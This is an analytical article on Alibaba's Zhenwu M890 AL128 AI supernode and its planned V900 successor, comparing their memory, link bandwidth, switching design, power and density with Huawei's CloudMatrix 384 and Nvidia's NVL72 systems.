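At launch, the machine was running two very large models, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Alibaba Cloud called the machine the first supernode in China to run a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to ChinaTechNews. At one byte each, these parameters need 2,400 gigabytes, about a quarter of the machine's memory. The earlier group of 16 Zhenwu 810E chips had only 1,536 gigabytes, so the model would have fitted only at less than one byte per parameter, with little space left for the KV cache.

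Alibaba Cloud also says that one unit can run mixture-of-experts models of up to 10 trillion parameters. As calculated earlier, a model of that size fits in the unit's memory only if its parameters are stored as four-bit numbers, which would leave about 4,200 gigabytes for everything else.

Whether customers accept an unfamiliar accelerator often depends on its software. T-Head open-sourced the software for its Zhenwu chips in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). The SAIL package supports PyTorch and Megatron-LM, which developers use to build and train models, and the inference programs vLLM and SGLang. According to 钟, customers can move their work to the M890 without changing their code.

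Software that runs on a chip without changes may still run slowly, as one of Alibaba's own experiments illustrates. The company gave its Qwen3.7-Max model a task description and access to an M890, a chip that had not appeared in the model's training. The model worked alone for 35 hours, made more than 1,000 calls to software tools and wrote a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator. Alibaba said the kernel ran ten times as fast as T-Head's official version. The company presented this as proof of the model's ability, but it also means that the official version ran at only a tenth of the speed the chip could reach.

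The size of the deployment is much harder to establish. IT168's *加快云上超节点算力规模化供给，阿里云超节点Q4将开新服* (2026) called the M890 service China's first cloud supernode cluster of 100,000 cards. In December, 快科技 wrote that a single cluster "can reach" that number, which is a maximum, not a count of installed chips. A cluster of 100,000 cards would fill about 780 AL128 racks.

Statements about sales are similarly vague. Alibaba's supernode had entered "scaled sales" by 20 August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Yet ChinaTechNews reported a month later that Alibaba Cloud would start bringing its supernodes online at commercial scale "this quarter". Wu Jiesheng, who heads Alibaba Cloud's elastic computing business, gave a more concrete figure in September, saying that more than a hundred businesses had started using the service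 in a little over 30 days.

T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May 2026. Most were probably the 810E, because the M890 formally debuted the same day Alibaba published the figure. The company has not released a breakdown by model or said how many chips went to its own data centres. Reports in August and September still used the May figure. More than 400 external customers had deployed the chips by May, including China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and SPD Bank, and that number passed 650 by early August.

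The second location, Zhongwei in the Ningxia region, opened on 7 December, on the fourth-quarter schedule Alibaba Cloud had announced in September. The units there also have T-Head's Panmai 920, a network card for RDMA. T-Head now supplies the accelerators, the switches between them and the network cards that connect them to the rest of the cluster.

Alibaba's growth now also depends on its own chips. Its cloud revenue rose by 53% in the quarter to September, but Sean (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud* that chief executive Eddie Wu expected growth to slow to 30–45% until more of these chips ship. Alibaba might also scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the meantime.

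### The V900 and a domain of more than 1,000 chips

T-Head announced the next accelerator, the Zhenwu V900, at the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026. It has 216 gigabytes of memory and 1,200 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth, and T-Head says it has three times the performance of the M890. The company also says a new ICN Switch system can connect more than 1,000 of these chips at full bandwidth, with a shared set of memory addresses (Wu, 2026, *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*).

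Alibaba plans to release both the chip and its supernode in the first quarter of 2027, according to *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026), an article on the company's November results. T-Head's May roadmap had originally scheduled the chip for the third quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. Another chip, the J900, is due in 2028.

The table combines the published specifications with the totals they imply. The V900 row assumes a domain of exactly 1,000 chips.

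| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Link bandwidth per chip | Chips per domain | Memory per domain | Link bandwidth per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | 96 GB | 700 GB/s | 16 | 1.5 TB | 11.2 TB/s |
| Zhenwu M890 | 144 GB | 800 GB/s | 64 | 9.2 TB | 51.2 TB/s |
| Zhenwu V900 (planned) | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 1,000 | 216 TB | 1,200 TB/s |

A V900 domain would therefore reach 1.2 petabytes per second, the level that Alibaba's English statement wrongly gave the M890 machine.

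IT168 reports a bandwidth of 200 petabits per second and a network delay of 6 microseconds for the new generation. The bandwidth figure most likely refers to the scale-out network of a cluster of 500,000 accelerators, the size Alibaba says the new machines can form. If each accelerator had a 400-gigabit connection to that network, the total would be exactly 200 petabits per second. A single domain of 1,000 V900 chips would have only 9.6 petabits per second of link bandwidth, too little to account for the figure.

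The new supernode departs from Alibaba Cloud's 2025 argument for about 128 GPUs per domain. At that time, the company expected domains of 256 or more only for models with more than 100 trillion parameters. About 18 months later, it plans to sell domains of more than 1,000 chips, although the largest Qwen models it has announced will have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 47 V900 chips.

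Training may explain much of the change. Alibaba Cloud had justified 128 chips mainly by inference, whereas T-Head intends the V900 supernode for training trillion-parameter models as well as for heavy use by AI agents. Eddie Wu said in November that the Qwen team was already training its next generation of models on T-Head chips, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量，承载内外部模型训练、推理需求*. Larger domains can also make up for weaker individual chips, though Alibaba has not given that as a reason.

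All its links will be optical, using a technology Alibaba calls SNPO. The new machine is well above the domain size at which the company in 2025 expected to adopt optics, but Alibaba has not published its lane speed or the cost of its optics. Its scale and cabling are closer to the network team's UPN512 plan than to the original AL128, although it uses T-Head's ICN Switch instead of the Ethernet switches in that plan. Alibaba has also not said whether the new supernode keeps a single switching stage, which would require switch chips with more than 1,000 ports, compared with 64 in the first AL128.

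T-Head's server CPU plans go in the same direction. Its future Yitian 750 will connect directly to Zhenwu accelerators through the company's proprietary ICN protocol. The 2025 rack separated CPUs from accelerators so that operators could choose each independently, but only CPUs that support ICN will have this direct connection.

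## How it compares with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72

The AL128 is usually compared with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The three supernodes differ so much in size that comparing whole products is misleading. The scale-up domain is a better unit of comparison because a model can run across it at full speed. Alibaba's scale-up domain has 64 M890 accelerators, which is half of an AL128 rack and the unit that cloud customers rent.

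### The two rivals

CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 CPUs in a single domain. Huawei Cloud released it in April 2025 and first installed it in Ulanqab, where Alibaba later opened its M890 service, according to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026). The system fills 16 racks, 12 with 32 accelerators each and four with switches.

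Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes two levels of switching. Each node of eight accelerators has seven first-level switch chips on its board. Another 112 chips in the switch racks, each with 48 ports, one per node, connect the nodes. The machine therefore has 448 switch chips, more than one per accelerator, whereas Alibaba's 64-accelerator domain probably has 16.

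The CloudMatrix 384 sends data between nodes as light. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. They say the machine has no copper at all, but the links between an accelerator and the switch chips on its own board are presumably electrical.

NVL72 has 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, connected by copper links. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes the wiring of the GB300 version, which has more memory than the GB200 but the same link bandwidth. Each GPU has 18 ports, one to each of 18 switch chips, so data between any two GPUs passes through only one of these chips. Alibaba's domain is wired in almost the same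 way, with 16 ports per accelerator. Both companies put four accelerators in each removable unit.

### The figures on one scale

Most comparisons of the Huawei and Nvidia machines are based on SemiAnalysis's estimates from April 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces in full. By these estimates, CloudMatrix has 300 petaflops of computing power in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, while NVL72 has 180. CloudMatrix has 49.2 terabytes of accelerator memory, compared with 13.8 for NVL72, and draws 559 kW of power, compared with 145.

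Test results in Huawei's paper provide a check on the first of these figures. Each accelerator processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second, which the paper equates to 4.45 tokens per second per teraflops. This implies about 1,503 teraflops per accelerator with 8-bit numbers. Such chips usually run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so 384 of them would reach about 289 petaflops. China Research Collective gives the same total, which is 4% below SemiAnalysis's estimate.

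For NVL72, Nvidia lists 360 petaflops, twice SemiAnalysis's figure. The higher number applies only with sparsity, a technique in which the GPU skips half of a model's parameters because developers have set them to zero. Most language models don't use it, so 180 is the fairer number. Comparing Nvidia's 360 with Huawei's 300 would wrongly rank NVL72 ahead of CloudMatrix 384.

Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes of memory for the NVL72, or 186 gigabytes per GPU, slightly below the 192 that SemiAnalysis assumed. Huawei's total is consistent with *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which gives 64 gigabytes for each of the two dies (pieces of silicon) in an Ascend 910C, or 49.2 terabytes for the whole machine.

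Bandwidth is harder to compare. Huawei's paper gives one-way figures, while Nvidia's 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU covers both directions, or 0.9 each way. SemiAnalysis estimates 350 gigabytes per second one way for the Ascend 910C, and Hu and colleagues put it at nearly 400. T-Head announced 800 gigabytes per second for the M890, but neither CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) nor Wccftech specifies whether that covers one direction or both. The table therefore shows two possible values for Alibaba.

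| | Alibaba, M890 domain | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per scale-up domain | 64 | 384 | 72 |
| Switching stages | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Link medium | Copper, direct connectors | Optical between nodes | Copper |
| Memory per domain | 9.2 TB | 49.2 TB | 13.4 TB |
| One-way bandwidth per accelerator | 0.4 or 0.8 TB/s | 0.35–0.39 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| One-way bandwidth per domain | 25.6 or 51.2 TB/s | 134–151 TB/s | 64.8 TB/s |
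| BF16 compute, without sparsity | | 289–300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Estimated power draw | | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Floor space | Half of a double-width rack | 16 racks | 1 rack |

Alibaba's domain has the least memory of the three, which matters for the largest models. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each is too big for 64 M890s, but it fits in NVL72 with 3.4 terabytes to spare and takes up only a fifth of CloudMatrix's memory.

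The M890's link speed comes close to that of Nvidia's GPU if T-Head counted only one direction, and is about the same as the Ascend 910C's if it counted both.

### Is the AL128 four times as dense?

According to the trade-press article *China's supernode boom sends warning to Nvidia*, the AL128 has four times the "compute density" of CloudMatrix. The number evidently comes from dividing the AL128's 128 accelerators per rack by the 32 in a Huawei compute rack.

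The AL128 rack is twice as wide as a standard rack, so it holds 64 accelerators per standard rack width, twice as many as Huawei's compute racks. Huawei also needs four racks for switches, while Alibaba fits its switches into the same rack as the accelerators. Counting all 16 racks, CloudMatrix averages 24 accelerators per rack, so the AL128 is about 2.7 times as dense. NVL72 fits 72 accelerators and its switches into a single-width rack, making it slightly denser than the AL128.

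These ratios don't measure computing power. CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many accelerators as NVL72, but SemiAnalysis puts an Ascend 910C at 780 teraflops and a Blackwell GPU at 2,500, so the whole system is only about 1.7 times as powerful. Per rack, NVL72 provides 180 petaflops and CloudMatrix about 19.

It is unclear how the M890 compares because Alibaba has not published its computing speed. The unofficial and doubtful figure of 0.6 petaflops per chip would give a 64-chip domain about 38 petaflops, roughly a fifth of NVL72's total from almost as many accelerators. At that speed, the AL128 would have twice CloudMatrix's computing power per rack width, again counting Huawei's switch racks.

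According to the same trade-press article, another Chinese machine, Sugon's scaleX640, has a twentyfold lead over Huawei in computing power. It has 640 accelerators in a cabinet, and 640 divided by 32 is 20, so this claim also seems to be based on the number of chips.

### Power

SemiAnalysis estimates that CloudMatrix uses 1.87 watts per teraflops and NVL72 uses 0.81, a ratio of 2.3. The text of Patel and colleagues' article gives a ratio of 2.5 because it assumes a larger gap in total power. CloudMatrix uses only 1.8 times as much power as NVL72 per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per terabyte of memory capacity. Its disadvantage should therefore be smaller in decode, where the chips spend much of their time reading memory, than in prefill or training.

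Patel and colleagues argue that China can accept the extra electricity use because it is short of advanced chips, not power. A rough calculation supports this. Enough NVL72 racks to supply 300 petaflops would draw about 242 kW, or 317 kW less than CloudMatrix. At the 2025 price of $56 per megawatt-hour that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, the extra 317 kW would cost about $156,000 a year. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that supernodes often cost more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. The extra electricity would therefore cost about 1% of the purchase price per year, plus the cost of additional cooling.

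The AL128 can't be included in this ranking yet because its 350 kW is a capacity, whereas the figures for CloudMatrix (559 kW) and NVL72 (145 kW) are estimates of actual use. Dividing by the number of accelerators gives 2.7 kW for the AL128, 2.0 for NVL72 and 1.5 for CloudMatrix, but this doesn't mean that an M890 uses more power than a Blackwell GPU. Alibaba Cloud built the rack to take several generations of chips and presumably left room for ones that use more power. Estimating the AL128's efficiency would require both the M890's actual power consumption and its computing speed.

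### Huawei's bet on numbers

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. This requires optical links, because electrical ones can't easily span 16 racks, and a second level of switches, because Huawei's 48-port switch chips can't each connect to all 384 accelerators. The resulting system has more total computing power, memory and memory bandwidth than NVL72, and it uses chips that are available in China.

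The strongest evidence for the design is Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Huawei used 160 accelerators for the decode phase and placed one expert on each die, which would not fit in a domain of 64 or 72 chips. Each accelerator generated 1,943 tokens per second with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. When the limit was 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second.

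It is unclear how much of this result came from the large domain. The same paper reports that DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens per second per GPU on Nvidia's older H800. DeepSeek spread the decode work over 144 GPUs in 18 ordinary servers connected by InfiniBand. Huawei's 5% advantage is modest for such an elaborate network, though the chips differ and a service's average is not a controlled test. Huawei compared its machine only with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and not with NVL72.

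Huawei's 2025 paper reported that the second switching level adds less than a microsecond of delay between nodes and reduces bandwidth by under 3%. Hu and colleagues, a team that includes Huawei engineers, later found larger differences. Access to another accelerator's memory took 0.7 microseconds within a node and 2.1 between nodes, and bandwidth fell from 170 to 150 gigabytes per second, or 12%. The additional 1.4 microseconds would take up 14 to 35% of the 4 to 10 microseconds that the earlier estimate allowed for each exchange. This supports Alibaba Cloud's preference for a single stage, at least where each token has to arrive quickly. Huawei argues, however, that most AI work depends more on bandwidth than on delay.

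Optical links also fail more often than copper ones. *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), a presentation by the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, reports 3.9 brief link interruptions a day in a supernode of 512 accelerators. An interruption of more than a tenth of a second can crash a chip waiting for data from another chip's memory. Liao says backup light paths and automatic retransmission can make the links a hundred times more reliable. He also shows that the network in a large, fully switched supernode can cost more than the computing hardware.

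Nvidia has weighed the same trade-off. In 2022, it announced a 256-GPU system called Ranger with optical links and two levels of switches, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues attribute the decision to the system's cost, power consumption and unreliability.

Software may be a bigger obstacle for customers. Huawei's engineers call moving existing programs to CANN, the company's software for Ascend chips, "almost friction-free". But *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a much more difficult experience with two DeepSeek-based models on a server of 16 Ascend 910 accelerators. Yu had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's version of the inference program vLLM and switch off several features meant to speed it up. Under sustained load, chip faults repeatedly stopped the service. Both models eventually gave correct results.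 Yu used a single server and recent models with unusual components, so an established model on CloudMatrix might cause less trouble.

Better software can also recover a lot of lost performance. Hu and colleagues wrote a new communication library for CloudMatrix and raised inference throughput by a factor of 1.9 on the same hardware.

### Nvidia's fewer, stronger chips

One Blackwell GPU has about as much computing power as three Ascend 910Cs, so the same job needs fewer chips and fewer links between them. Nvidia can therefore keep the whole domain in one rack, connected by copper cables and one switching stage. SemiAnalysis credits this single-stage network for NVL72's dominance in serving large mixture-of-experts models.

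Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, adds to its advantage. Developers generally write AI programs for CUDA first and adapt them to other chips later. Many of Yu's difficulties arose because Huawei's version of vLLM did not yet support features that already worked on Nvidia GPUs.

The NVL72's main weakness for Chinese companies is that they can't legally buy it, because the US export licences of 2026 were for older chips. Alibaba's practical competitor in China is therefore Huawei. Outside China, the NVL72's limit of 72 GPUs matters more. A model that needs more memory than one rack has must use the scale-out network, where SemiAnalysis lists one 400-gigabit connection per GPU, an eighteenth of the GPU's one-way bandwidth inside the rack.

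### Alibaba's small domain for inference

Alibaba chose a domain close to Nvidia's in size and wiring, but it doesn't have access to chips like Nvidia's. If Alibaba Cloud is right that 64 to 128 accelerators are enough for most inference, customers avoid paying for thousands of optical modules and a second layer of switches they rarely need. They can also rent 64 chips without occupying part of a much larger machine.

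This argument is reasonable for models that fit comfortably in 9.2 terabytes. It weakens as models grow, since Alibaba can't compensate for slower chips by adding more of them to the domain. If the M890's performance is close to the unofficial figure of 0.6 petaflops, a customer would need almost five 64-chip units, connected by the scale-out network, to match the computing power of one NVL72.

Alibaba's single stage should also shorten delays, but its figure of less than 150 nanoseconds between chips isn't comparable with Huawei's measurements. Hu and colleagues found that even the two dies inside one Ascend package took 200 nanoseconds to reach each other's memory. Liao's presentation gives 150 nanoseconds as a target for one hop through a supernode's network. Alibaba's figure probably describes a similar hop and excludes the time a program needs to start the transfer and the time the memory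 needs to respond.

The greatest weakness of Alibaba's supernode is the lack of independent evidence about it. Huawei has published the speed of a named model under stated conditions, and outside researchers have documented the faults in its software. Alibaba has published no comparable test of the M890 supernode, and Wang reported that T-Head opened its software to outside developers only in July 2026. No outsider has examined Alibaba's machine, so customers comparing the two Chinese systems know much more about what can go wrong with Huawei's, and this makes Huawei's look worse.

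### The current rivals

Both competitors have since introduced newer machines. Huawei first physically showed its Ascend 950 supernode, with 1,024 accelerators in one domain, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. 杨 reports computing power of 1 exaflops, or 1,000 petaflops, with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. Huawei sells the machine as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and multiplying its specifications for a single cabinet by 16 gives slightly lower totals of about 0.94 and 1.83 exaflops. The BF16 total is about 498 petaflops.

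These figures also mean that each new chip delivers 486 teraflops in BF16, compared with 750 to 780 for an Ascend 910C. Its links are more than twice as fast, at 840 gigabytes per second one way. Huawei's new system therefore has over three times as much link bandwidth per unit of computation as CloudMatrix, which suits models that need chips to exchange data constantly.

The new machine also removes the AL128's density advantage over Huawei's compute racks, since each of its cabinets is 60 centimetres wide and holds 64 accelerators. Huawei says each cabinet uses about 100 kW, but it also describes the power supply as 100 kW, so the usage figure may be an upper limit.

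The Atlas 950's wiring probably brings Huawei closer to Alibaba's views on copper. In a 2025 presentation, Liao proposed cabinets with 64 accelerators and 16 CPUs, direct electrical links inside each cabinet and one layer of optical switches between them. The Atlas 950 has the same number of accelerators and CPUs per cabinet, and it uses optical links between cabinets. According to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, the design can grow to 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets, 32 of them for communication, covering about 1,000 square metres. However, Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 accelerators.

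Nvidia's latest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 72 GPUs, but each one is more powerful. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as 64 M890s, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Hsiao's *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell version. By mid-November, racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

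Nvidia also plans a larger rack, Kyber NVL144. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions rumours that it has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, did not address them. If the rumours are true and Alibaba keeps to its schedule, the V900 supernode with more than 1,000 accelerators will be on sale well before Kyber.
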